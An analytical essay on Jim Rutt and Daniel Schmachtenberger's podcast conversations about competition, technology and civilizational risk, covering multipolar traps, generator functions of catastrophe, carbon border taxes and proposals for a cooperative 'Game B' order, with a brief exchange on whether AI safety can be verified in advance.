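# Jim Rutt and Daniel Schmachtenberger on technology, AI and civilizational risk

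## Who are Rutt and Schmachtenberger, and what did they discuss?

Jim Rutt was an American technology executive who later studied complex systems and hosted an interview podcast, The Jim Rutt Show. Daniel Schmachtenberger writes and speaks about why civilizations fail and what a lasting one would need. Between August 2019 and April 2021 they recorded three conversations for Rutt's show. They discussed whether societies built on competition can survive increasingly powerful technologies, including AI, and what would have to change if they cannot. Schmachtenberger argued that such societies will destroy themselves unless people find a new basis for cooperation. Rutt shared much of the worry but kept asking why ordinary reform would not be enough and how anyone would get from the present order to a new one.

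The show publishes rough transcripts that neither its staff nor Schmachtenberger has revised, and it asks readers to check before quoting them. The arguments are clear enough, but the exact wording is less certain.

### The two men

Rutt came to the subject from business. In *Ep80 Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking*, Civilization Emerging's transcript of the second conversation, he says that in 1980 he was working for The Source, which he calls the first consumer online service. He and his colleagues thought that easy access to information would strengthen democracy, a hope he later called naive. He blames the shift from user fees to advertising. Until about 2004, by his account, most good online information cost money, and the operator also bore the cost of each user's time online, so both sides wanted the user to find the answer and leave. Once computing and bandwidth became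 cheap enough for advertising to cover the whole bill, the operator earned more the longer people stayed, and whatever held their attention spread. Rutt insists that nobody designed this outcome.

He later became the first chief technology officer of Thomson-Reuters, according to the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University. Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt* records that in 1999 he joined Network Solutions, which ran the .com, .net and .org internet domains, and as its chief executive negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign. From 2002 he was affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems, whose many interacting parts make them hard to predict. Rutt says he chaired it from 2009 through 2012.

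As the guest on *EP 332 Worldviews*, Rutt recalled concluding, while a senior executive at a multinational, that exponential growth on a finite planet is a bad idea and that the economic system, particularly advertising, drives it. Complexity research later persuaded him that people badly overrate how much they know and can control. Someone who holds both beliefs wants to change the whole system but doubts that anyone can foresee what the change would do. Rutt raised this difficulty with Schmachtenberger in 2019.

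AI became a formal part of Rutt's work late. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which studies whether computers could be conscious, launched in May 2025 with Rutt as chairman. By May 2026 he had become chairman emeritus, according to Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness*. Virginia Tech now lists him "In Memoriam" as a member of a research institute's advisory board, which implies that he has died, though the listing gives no date.

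In 2019 Rutt introduced Schmachtenberger as an independent thinker and a co-founder of the Neurohacker Collective, a supplement company. A year later Rutt described Schmachtenberger's central interest as long-term civilization design, or finding better ways for people to collectively understand the world, decide what matters and make choices. He surveys the ways a civilization might end, looks for causes they share, and treats the absence of those causes as a specification for a society that could last. Rutt told him that his outlook was perhaps both the most dire and the most hopeful he knew of. Schmachtenberger calls this outlook the "hard fork hypothesis", which holds that civilization either fails or becomes something radically different and much better.

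Jordan Hall, an associate of Rutt's who also appears in the transcripts under his earlier name, Jordan Greenhall, introduced the two.

### Three conversations

The first appeared on August 12, 2019, as The Jim Rutt Show's *EP7 Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Evolution of Technology* (2019). They discussed how human invention differs from biological evolution, and why that difference makes competition dangerous. The main question was whether survival requires a new social order or whether democracies can repair the one they have. Rutt argued for repair, but in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7* he says he is playing the "cheerful skeptic" and warns more than once that this moderate position may not be his own.

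The Jim Rutt Show released *EP80 Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking* on September 28, 2020. Sensemaking is the work of finding out what is true before deciding what to do. The episode asks how a public can govern itself when its members no longer share a picture of events. Schmachtenberger said that a Trump supporter and a Biden supporter could each scroll through Facebook for ten hours and might not see a single news item in common. He put his hopes in education, emotional self-control and better habits of argument, which he thinks past democracies depended on. Rutt agreed that people need better thinking tools, but he doubted that any amount of schooling would let individuals keep up with problems of this scale. He wanted new institutions to do more of this work. One candidate was liquid democracy, in which voters can hand their proxy on a given topic to someone better informed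 and take it back at any time.

The third conversation, the Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 030* (2021), is dated April 22, 2021. It covered the Consilience Project, a nonprofit publisher that Schmachtenberger and others had just launched. The main question was whether such a project could help the public understand its problems well enough to build new institutions from below. Rutt began by disclosing that he had advised the project since near its beginning, and his involvement shows in the tone. He asked what the project was, whom it was for and how a movement might grow around it, and he challenged Schmachtenberger much less than in the two earlier episodes.

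Schmachtenberger said on The Jim Rutt Show that the project would publish essays on social theory, assessments of current situations, and what he called "meta news", which traces how rival accounts of one event arose. The first meta news piece was about whether someone had planted bricks at the George Floyd protests of 2020 to provoke riots. The team processed every article it could find from the period, a couple of thousand in all, and still left some of the questions open. The project would not run advertising, charge readers or accept donations with conditions attached. It would close after five years and publish a review of its own performance because, Schmachtenberger said, an organization that depends on a problem to survive has a reason never to solve it.

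That episode is the latest known recording of the two men together. Their comments on AI since 2023 come from separate interviews, in which neither was responding to the other.

### The multipolar trap

Much of the argument in the first conversation depends on the idea of a multipolar trap, which also comes up in the later ones. In such a trap, each competitor gains by doing something harmful, and all end up worse off because any competitor that stopped alone would lose out to the others. "Multipolar" means there are several powers, with nobody above them who can enforce a truce.

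In this example, two firms are developing the same risky product. Each can either restrain itself by spending time on safety or race. In the table below, the first number in each pair is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B restrains, Firm A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A gets one more unit by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by restraining. Neither firm has to be malicious or mistaken for this to happen, since a manager who sees the whole table still does best by racing.

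A promise between the firms does not help, since each gains by breaking it. A penalty works if it exceeds the one unit that a firm gains by racing. With a fine of 1.5, a firm that races alone nets 2.5 instead of 4, so restraint becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. Rutt used a television mobster as his example, saying that the answer to the dilemma is a Tony Soprano who kills whoever defects. Much of the later dispute between the two men concerns who could enforce such penalties between countries.

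The example makes restraint harder by having the firms meet only once. Suppose instead that they meet repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Breaking the truce now gains a firm one unit in this round and loses it one unit in every later round. If the firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, the later losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*), which reaches 1 when *d* is one half. So firms that value the next round at least half as much as the current one can keep a truce without an enforcer, as long as each can see what the other does and survives to the next round. Schmachtenberger doubts both conditions. He argues that competitors who hold back lose in the short term, before any long-term benefit arrives, and that everyone has reasons to hide what they are doing.

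His own examples involve many players. A factory that dumps waste in a river makes the water only slightly worse and saves the cost of treatment. The factory has moved that cost onto other people, which makes it an externality. Competitors see the factory's higher margins and copy it, until the fish are dead and everybody is worse off. In 2019 he applied the same reasoning to loggers who cut trees faster than they need to because a rival will otherwise take them, and to states that build AI weapons because another state has. Race dynamics are the form of the trap in which firms or governments speed up or cut safety because they fear falling behind.

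None of this is very new, and neither man claimed it was. Schmachtenberger introduced the trap as a generalization of the tragedy of the commons, the arms race and the race to the bottom. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt told him it was "a slight generalization" of familiar game theory and recommended Mancur Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action*, which explains why small groups with a strong interest tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Rutt's description is fair, since the table above is the standard prisoner's dilemma with firms in place of prisoners. The phrase "multipolar trap" became common largely through *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which gathered many such cases under one name. Schmachtenberger adds the claim that the trap operates among individuals, companies, countries and trading blocs at once, so a government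 that frees its own firms from one race may still be caught in another with its neighbours.

### Game A, Game B and the metacrisis

Rutt and his associates call the present competitive order Game A. Rutt half-jokingly dates its start to 1694, when the Bank of England was founded, and he includes the development of calculus and England's Glorious Revolution in that beginning. Most people were then so poor, and the human population so small, that worrying about limits to growth would have seemed absurd. In his account, Game A's task was to give nearly everyone a tolerably good life, and it had done so in the West by about 1955. He objects that nobody built brakes into Game A, since it didn't need any at the start.

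Game B is the cooperative order that was supposed to replace it. The idea grew out of a political programme that Rutt, Greenhall and others drew up some years before 2019, whose highest goal was people's self-actualization. Members called one another "peer" and accepted a duty to treat each other as equals, whatever their differences in wealth or power. That first effort failed because it lacked a believable route from one order to the other, but the name survived as a label for a loose movement. Rutt said in 2020 that both he and Schmachtenberger had been involved at various times. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jim Rutt* credits Rutt as executive producer of a film, *An Initiation to Game~B*.

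Schmachtenberger takes the word "game" literally. In Game A, he said in 2021, a good choice comes to mean one that does not lose to a rival's, and Game B requires a change in the game theory itself. In the example of the two firms, he wants to change the payoffs in the table so that neither firm can get ahead by making the other worse off. He calls such an arrangement "anti-rivalrous", meaning that the parties' gains rise and fall together. This is a goal for Game B, with very little detail about how it would work from day to day. He conceded this in 2019, when he said that an adequate blueprint still had to become clear.

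The third term, metacrisis, refers to the view that ecological, military, technological and political crises share causes and that societies must address them together. The idea appears in the first conversation, where Schmachtenberger told Rutt that the many possible catastrophes come from a few common "generator functions", his term for causes that each produce many different risks. He added that preventing one catastrophe would leave little time before the next. In 2021 he said the problem was how issues such as climate change and relations between the United States and China fit together, and the incentives underneath them, rather than any one issue alone. The word "metacrisis" itself appears in none of the three transcripts, which extend to April 2021, and it is unclear when each man adopted it.

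The claim that the crises share causes distinguishes a metacrisis from a list of separate problems. If the crises merely coincided, governments could address them one at a time, with a climate treaty or an arms agreement, and each success would make the world safer.

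## Why would competition with ever stronger technology end in collapse?

Schmachtenberger's argument that the crises share causes starts with biology. In 2019 he told Rutt that people who model markets and states on natural selection overlook a basic difference between evolution and invention. He credits much of this idea to Forrest Landry, a philosopher and frequent guest on Rutt's show.

### Evolution and technology

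On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger described evolution as a process of mutation, survival and reproduction. Radiation, viruses and copying errors alter the genes of lions and gazelles at similar rates, so neither species improves rapidly while the other stays the same. Selection also keeps the two species evenly matched. When lions get a little faster, they catch the slowest gazelles, the quicker ones breed, and the next generation of gazelles is faster too. Power also stays fairly even within a species. He estimates that the strongest lion is perhaps twice as powerful as the median one, so even a lion that killed everything it could would do limited damage.

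Tools broke this balance. A chimp can notice that one rock cuts better than another, but early humans understood what made a rock sharp and could make a sharper one. Schmachtenberger counts language and forms of organization as technology too, because they depend on abstract thought. Ideas change much faster than genes and can change in one place while everything around them stays the same. He compares this to lions suddenly becoming a thousand times faster, eating every gazelle and then dying out. Humans escaped that fate by moving. Polar bears do badly outside the Arctic, but people who had overhunted one region made new clothes and tools and became the top predator in the next.

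Opponents in nature are less evenly matched than this account suggests. Pathogens evolve far faster than the animals they infect, and a predator that reaches a new island can wipe out its prey. But the argument depends only on technology outpacing evolution by a wide margin, as it does when fishing fleets improve their nets much faster than fish can adapt.

To show how far humans have already taken over, Rutt said in 2019 that humans and their domesticated animals make up most of the mass of large mammals, and that domesticated birds make up 70% of the mass of all birds. In 2021 he put the bird figure at about 85%. Published estimates largely support him. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans account for 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets for 59%, and wild mammals for 5%. Poultry account for about 71% of bird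 biomass, but estimates of wild birds vary so much that the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Rutt was wrong to extend the 70% to the whole "biome". According to Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*, livestock make up only 4% of all animal biomass, since fish, insects and other small creatures weigh far more in total.

The same research suggests that the limit isn't fixed, because technology has raised it. Our World in Data reports that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled since 1850 because fossil fuels, fertilizer and better crops let farmers feed many more animals. Wild mammals didn't share in the gain, and their biomass has fallen by about 85% over the past 100,000 years.

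### The power ratchet

When one human group uses a better weapon or a better way to extract resources, its rivals see it, copy it and improve on it. No single invention gives a lasting advantage, so every group has to keep inventing. Copying restores the balance between rivals, much as the gazelles' extra speed did in the story of the fast lion, but it leaves all the rivals more powerful. The forests, fisheries and bystanders they harm have not become better able to withstand that power. Schmachtenberger says opting out has not protected groups either, because warlike cultures slaughtered the more peaceful ones.

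At some point, increasing power creates a different kind of problem. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, Schmachtenberger gave the example of the atomic bomb, which continued a line of weapons that included the catapult and the cannon. Earlier wars ruined the people who lived nearby, but a nuclear war could ruin everyone. Rutt made a similar point about companies. He said the largest business in what is now the United States had fewer than 100 workers in 1776, so a family could still make sense of the difference in power between itself and the firm, which it can't do with Amazon.

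Schmachtenberger says greater efficiency does not solve the problem. He cites the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. If engines need 20% less energy for the same work, uses that were once too expensive become profitable, and total consumption can rise.

He expects collapse because, he claims, growing harm on a finite planet must end badly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the harm done each year is 1% of what the world can absorb and doubles every ten years. It would reach the limit in about 66 years, and a discovery that doubled the limit would delay this by only ten years.

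But harm need not grow as fast as power. If technological power grows at rate *g* and the harm per unit of power falls at rate *r*, total harm grows at roughly *g* − *r*. When *r* equals *g*, harm stays level however powerful the technology becomes. Schmachtenberger assumes that *r* will stay too small but gives no measurement of it.

Some of Schmachtenberger's own examples count against the assumption. In 2024 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that leaded gasoline stopped engines from knocking but damaged human intelligence on a huge scale. Governments later banned it for cars, and driving kept growing. He also said that peoples of the Pacific Northwest had rules that better fishing hooks should be used to spend less time fishing rather than catch more fish. In both cases somebody had to make a rule and get others to follow it, and Schmachtenberger doubts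 that rivals can do this reliably. Cleaner technology is also less reassuring when it comes to weapons, since one large war could cause more harm than decades of cleaner industry had prevented.

### Three generator functions

The ratchet is the first of the three generator functions that Schmachtenberger gave Rutt. He defines a rivalrous game as one in which a group tries to get ahead in ways that can hurt outsiders or shared resources. He thinks such games destroy their players once exponential technology multiplies the stakes. As in any multipolar trap, nobody has to be malicious for this to happen. If a forest is worth more as farmland, somebody will eventually clear it.

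The second is the replacement of complex systems by complicated ones. In this vocabulary, a complex system organizes and repairs itself, as a forest does after a fire or skin does after a cut. A complicated system, such as a laptop, may have just as many parts, but it stays broken until someone fixes it. As people turn trees into planks and houses, a growing share of what they depend on cannot repair itself. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, an undated statement of the theory from Civilization Emerging, adds that industry wears down nature's ability to recover by taking materials from one place and piling up waste in another.

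This second cause has had the most careful treatment from someone else. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, cites Schmachtenberger and works out when growing fragility would lead to collapse. Take a system that needs all *N* of its parts, where part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ. The chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

If a system has 100 parts that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Failures in real systems can be worse, because the parts do not fail independently. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Companies also have too little reason to prevent such failures. A company can lose no more than its own value, so it spends less on resilience than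 would be best for everyone who depends on it.

Manheim still calls this a hypothesis, and it depends on several conditions. Efficiency has to keep winning over robustness in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport. Weak points have to be hard to find in advance, and societies must lack the spare resources to build in protection anyway. For a general collapse, failures must also spread or happen at the same time, and people must be unable to go back to simpler methods. Computer networks are a counterexample, since engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Manheim answers that such designs protect mainly against the faults their designers expected. That is a fair answer, and it makes fragility a serious risk, but it does not prove Schmachtenberger's claim that collapse is inevitable.

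The third generator function is that people solve narrowly defined problems in ways that cause larger ones elsewhere. Schmachtenberger introduced it by saying that breaking things is easier than building them, but his examples concern side effects. The plow relieved local famines but later caused desertification and extinctions. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but brought climate change, oil spills and wars over oil. He argues that a solution has to be bigger or faster than a growing problem to overtake it. Its designers judge it by one or two measures, while its effects on everything else grow with it. In 2021 he added that using nitrogen fertilizer to grow plants that absorb carbon dioxide enlarges dead zones in the ocean.

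These side effects are real, but Schmachtenberger never works out whether they are larger than the original problems. To do so for the plow, he would have to count everyone farming has fed.

### Can anyone check that a technology is safe?

Schmachtenberger restated the third cause in more formal-sounding terms, saying that it takes far more information processing to ensure a technology has no harmful side effects than to invent it. The intuition is reasonable, because an inventor needs only one design that works, while a safety analyst has to rule out harm in every situation that might arise. If 30 yes-or-no conditions could affect the outcome, they can combine in more than a billion ways.

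He then said that safety analysis is "NP hard", while invention takes only polynomial time. A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*². NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. To show that safety analysis is NP-hard, Schmachtenberger would have to state exactly what the input and the question are, and then show that a known NP-hard problem can be turned into this one. He did neither, and Rutt agreed without asking him to. The claim about invention is also doubtful, since many design problems are themselves NP-hard. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that safety analysis is harder than invention, though it works as a metaphor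 for a real imbalance between them.

Landry later cited a proven result, Rice's theorem, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* (2023). The theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Landry compared the problem to deciding whether a message from aliens is safe before reading it. He concluded that nobody can establish in advance that an advanced AI is safe.

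Rutt disagreed, replying in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183* that nobody can guarantee a bridge will survive every earthquake or wind, yet engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Landry answered that engineers have reliable models of the loads on a bridge, whereas an AI system's outputs can feed back into its later inputs and take it beyond anything the tests covered. Rutt has the stronger argument about the theorem, which rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. Landry's point about feedback is still good, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

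In 2019 Rutt had his own reasons for pessimism about prediction. Even in some very simple systems, tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes, and people make forecasting harder still because they plan and react to one another. But he also argued that if safety requires foreseeing a new technology's effects, and nobody can foresee them, then the advice is "don't ever do anything", which is impossible.

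Schmachtenberger replied that people must become "safer vessels for power". He said that humans have always used their power both well and badly, and that a species that keeps doing so with vastly more power will destroy itself. He admitted that nobody knows how to bring about the change. His reply also doesn't answer most of Rutt's objection because, as Rutt said, kind and prudent people cannot predict complex systems either. Rutt asked again how anyone could evaluate a proposed change. The same difficulty applies to the new civilization Schmachtenberger hopes for, which would be a very large solution with side effects that nobody can foresee.

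He came closer to an answer in 2024, when he said on The Great Simplification that wisdom usually involves restraint, and that the best way to solve a problem is often to undo something instead of adding something new. People can act on this without good forecasts by preferring small steps that they can reverse, but it won't help with a technology that rivals have already copied.

### One crisis or many?

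Schmachtenberger told Rutt that he could prove the three generator functions account for every catastrophic risk, but that the proof would take longer than they had. He did not give it in any of their conversations. His other statements list different causes. The statement from Civilization Emerging attributes all human-caused risks to two causes and leaves out the third. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* uses "[Almost] all" instead of "all", and its examples of generator functions include broken feedback loops and short-term incentives. It also covers volcanoes and asteroids, which rivalry does not cause, although fragile power grids could make a natural disaster much worse.

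Even a complete list of causes might not be worth much. The first cause covers most intended harm and the third covers nearly all unintended harm, so together they sort disasters into types without explaining why one happens and another doesn't. A theory of causes should predict that weakening one cause will reduce several risks at once. That is plausible for rivalry, since less hostility between the great powers would probably make both nuclear war and an AI arms race less likely, but it is much harder to say what weakening the third cause would involve.

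An obvious objection to the claim that averting one disaster gains little time is that it treats very unequal threats as equal. Manheim's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose civilization faces ten independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of destroying it in any year. The combined risk is about 9.6% a year, so the average wait for disaster is a little over ten years. Removing one danger adds only about one year. Now suppose instead that one danger has a 9% chance each year and the other nine have a 0.1% chance each. The average wait is again about ten years, but removing the largest danger extends it to more than 110. Anyone who thinks one threat, such as AI, is far more likely than the rest to destroy civilization has good reason to work on it first.

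The best reply is that the list of dangers does not stay fixed. If rivalry keeps producing new weapons and new accidents, the remaining risk will grow. If that risk doubled every ten years, it would be back to about 9% a year after 33 years, which is much less than a century but hardly "little time". Schmachtenberger's argument doesn't require the threats to be equal, and in Civilization Emerging's risk list, disinformation is probably the closest to a point of no return. According to the same list, heavy investment could slow the dangers one at a time. Averting the largest first would then give slower work on the causes a chance to take effect.

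## Can reform stop these races, or is a new social order needed?

Rutt proposed repairing existing democracies as an alternative to a new civilization. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019 he argued, as the "cheerful skeptic", that governments could break money's hold on politics, perhaps with a constitutional amendment, and then charge people for the damage they do to others. He called this "parametric social democracy". The state would replace thousands of detailed regulations with about a dozen powerful taxes and limits, and let the market adjust.

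Rutt gave two examples. The first was a carbon tax that would start at $50 a ton and rise by $10 a year for 15 years, to $200. Making a ton of steel with coal releases roughly two tons of carbon dioxide, so the tax per ton of steel would rise from about $100 to $400, giving steelmakers a reason to pay for cleaner furnaces. The other was a 200% tax on advertising, which would raise the cost of a $100 advertisement to $300 and make it less profitable to create artificial demand. He said he had ten more such proposals.

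Schmachtenberger replied that repair of this kind was "formally impossible".

### Who could enforce the rules?

In the earlier example of the two firms, a large enough penalty made restraint the better choice. Schmachtenberger accepts this reasoning and told Rutt that it is one of the main justifications for having a state, but he doubts that anyone can impose the penalty.

Schmachtenberger argued that the politicians, judges and lobbyists who make the rules within a country have their own career and financial interests. If a law would cost an industry money, the industry backs the candidate who opposes it, and can hide the payments behind think tanks and offshore accounts. A multinational can also move its headquarters and pay its taxes elsewhere. The same donors oppose campaign finance reform. Rutt answered that every company has this problem with its self-interested employees and builds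 structures to keep it tolerable.

No such structure exists between countries. Schmachtenberger said that the United Nations cannot order a nuclear power to disarm, because nobody can invade a nuclear power. He expected the same problem to arise with individuals. If someone built a pandemic weapon and rigged it to go off when they died, no police force could make that person obey the law. Total surveillance was the only remedy he could see within the present system.

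These are serious obstacles, but a claim of formal impossibility needs a proof, and a single counterexample refutes it. Governments have often regulated rich industries against their will, as when they banned leaded gasoline, Schmachtenberger's own example. The lone attacker is harder to stop, because punishment won't deter someone who is ready to die. Governments can restrict the materials instead, as they do with enriched uranium, but that is much more difficult in biology, where the equipment is cheap and many laboratories have it.

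### Rules that rivals have kept

Rutt mentioned the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases of farmers and fishers who had shared a resource for generations without ruining it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Schmachtenberger is right that enforcers look after themselves, but in Törbel this gave the official a reason to enforce the rule. Schmachtenberger did not respond to Rutt's point, though he could have said that most of the successes Ostrom studied involved a few thousand people at most, who could see what their neighbours were taking.

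The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test, since it worked between countries. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members and paid poorer members to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of one banned chemical and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again without any country threatening military force.

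So reform can sometimes work. But the ozone treaty had unusual advantages, because only a few companies made the chemicals, affordable substitutes existed, and giving up the chemicals didn't weaken any country militarily. A treaty banning superintelligence would lack at least the last two advantages.

Nuclear weapons are closer to the case that worries Schmachtenberger. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today, mostly because Washington and Moscow each cut their stocks while watching the other do the same, though neither could force the other to. But both sides gave up weapons they hardly needed, and the remaining warheads are enough for a catastrophe.

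### Europe tries a carbon tariff

If one country taxes carbon, others can undercut it. In 2019 Rutt proposed a tariff on imports equal to the carbon tax the exporter had avoided, which he called a partial fix. Schmachtenberger predicted that countries such as Brazil and Russia would go on buying untaxed Chinese goods. The countries with the tax would then fall behind, he said, and their voters would demand its repeal.

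The European Union has since introduced a very similar measure, the carbon border adjustment mechanism. Since January 2026, it has imposed fees on the emissions from producing imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizer, electricity and hydrogen. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes it as a tool against carbon leakage, the movement of production to places where polluting is cheaper.

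The charge is a weak penalty for China. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the climate group Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that the exports covered by the charge make up only 0.8% of China's flat steel production. Even at Rutt's top rate of $200 a ton of carbon, a charge on 0.8% of emissions averages $1.60 a ton across the whole industry. Chinese firms could also send Europe their cleanest goods and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder estimates that this would cut the yearly fees from €1,385 million to €303 million once the scheme is fully phased in by 2034. Because prices in Europe should rise too, the exporters would gain €147 million overall. China would then have little reason to clean up the other 99% of its steel, much as Schmachtenberger predicted.

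The tariff has a second effect, which neither man discussed. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, so a government that taxes its own polluters keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the rules explicitly include Turkey's trading system. India launched a carbon market covering seven sectors in 2026, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets*. *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (IANS, 2026) describes how the Indian government has pressed the EU and Britain to recognize that market. Britain, which starts its own border charge in 2027, has agreed to recognize it, though exporters must still prove what they paid, according to Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* (2026). India may have had other reasons to create the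 market, but it clearly cares about the deduction.

Schmachtenberger's forecast of political pressure has held up fairly well. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that Europe imposed its carbon border charge unilaterally, according to Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India at COP31* (2026) also points to a retreat on climate policy within the EU. Canada went further and dropped its federal fuel charge in April 2025. This was the main reason carbon tax revenue fell 20% worldwide that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

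European negotiators nevertheless agreed on December 1, 2026, to add 417 products to the EU's carbon border levy from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal still needs formal adoption, and it allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances. Norway and Iceland will join the scheme in January 2027, as The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026) reports. Worldwide, governments now price just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions, at an average of nearly $21 a ton, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). That average is less than half of Rutt's starting rate.

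According to Civilization Emerging's transcript, Rutt suggested a harsher version in 2020, in which the rest of the world could use massive tariffs to choke off trade with China until it cooperated. A tariff equal to the missing tax only removes the advantage of cheating in one market, while these tariffs would punish China. They would also hurt the countries imposing them, and China could retaliate.

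Rutt presented this as coordination without a world government, which he opposes. He said he would accept one when humanity had five planets, so that if one government failed, the other four could recover and offer alternatives. Schmachtenberger doesn't want a world government either. He distinguishes government, which enforces law from above with a monopoly on violence, from governance, which is how people consider their effects and decide what to do. Since people now affect the whole atmosphere and ocean, he wants governance at that scale, in a form nobody has yet designed. The two men were close to agreement here, though only Rutt proposed a mechanism.

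### Sociopaths and private property

Any institution strong enough to enforce global rules would attract people who want power. Rutt raised this problem in 2019. He said that between 0.5% and 2% of people in essentially every society are sociopaths, and that from his experience as an executive, the share among top managers might be 10% or more. Schmachtenberger gave higher figures of 3% to 5% for people in developed countries and 30% for top executives at Fortune 500 companies.

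Researchers usually measure psychopathy, a closely related pattern of manipulation and lack of remorse. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled existing studies and estimated 4.5%, but only 1.2% among studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Each man's figure for the public is defensible, depending on the test. Their figures for executives look too high. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, assessed 203 corporate professionals whom their companies had picked for management training, and about 4% reached the checklist's usual threshold. The sample was neither random nor limited to top executives, so the study isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support a figure of 30%.

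The important disagreement is about where such people come from. Schmachtenberger thinks hierarchies attract and produce them, because each promotion goes to someone who has beaten a rival. Even a kind dictator has to keep satisfying the people one rank down, who could overthrow him. But in a tribe of 50 or 100, everybody sees what everybody else does, so a liar is soon found out. He concludes that social scientists mistake the effects of modern institutions for human nature.

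Rutt replied that anthropologists find sociopaths nearly everywhere, at a rate of at least half a percent, so any design must include defences against them. In 2020 he called himself a follower of James Madison, the American founder who wanted checks and balances because he assumed that bad people would eventually gain power. That is the safer assumption. If Schmachtenberger is right about conditioning, the checks make society a little less efficient, but if he is wrong, a single clever manipulator could take over a society that lacks them.

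Schmachtenberger proposed a different kind of defence, in which people live in groups small enough to notice when a member is becoming dangerous or ill, and look after that person. He called this a healthy form of surveillance, of many by many. When Rutt asked how anyone would organize it, Schmachtenberger said he knew of no model that would work while private property existed.

His reason is that owning a thing keeps others from using it, so people hoard and gain when things are scarce. He would replace ownership with access wherever possible, as supermarkets do with shopping carts. Shoppers don't bring their own, and nobody minds another shopper taking one because there are enough for the busiest hour. He thinks a shared fleet could meet everyone's transport needs with about a twentieth of today's vehicles. As an example of an anti-rivalrous arrangement, he describes people who take such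 access for granted. They would seek status through what they made, and each would benefit from the others' music and inventions.

The estimate for vehicles is doubtful. A twentieth of the fleet would be enough if each car now ran for 72 minutes a day and people spread their trips evenly over 24 hours, but they travel at rush hour. Shared rides would help, and even cutting the fleet to a fifth of its present size would save a great deal. The harder problem is that some goods stay scarce no matter how people organize them. Only so many homes can overlook a beach, and musicians who don't need money will still compete for listeners.

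Schmachtenberger also compared society to a body, whose organs store fat or calcium for whichever part needs it. But the cells in a body share nearly all their genes, and most can pass those genes on only if the whole body reproduces. Nothing similar guarantees that people's interests coincide.

Rutt hardly defended private property. He said it need not be kept and offered to consider any proposal. Yet he could have drawn a good reply from Ostrom, whom he mentioned himself. The villagers of Törbel owned their cows and fields privately but held the alpine pasture, the forests and the irrigation system in common, and this mixture worked.

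### Getting from here to there

Rutt was willing to assume that the new society would be better, but he called the transition the hard question. The first Game B effort had failed at that step. He said that people have built their careers and much of their self-respect on their place in the present order, and that hundreds of millions of Americans would have to give that place up.

Schmachtenberger began by arguing that the present order serves even the rich badly. No billionaire can buy the best phone engineers could make, because rival companies own the patents it would need. Drug companies neglect substances they can't patent. He said that many very wealthy people he had spoken to accepted the argument but had no idea how to begin. Rutt was skeptical and invited him to try the argument with the investor Peter Thiel.

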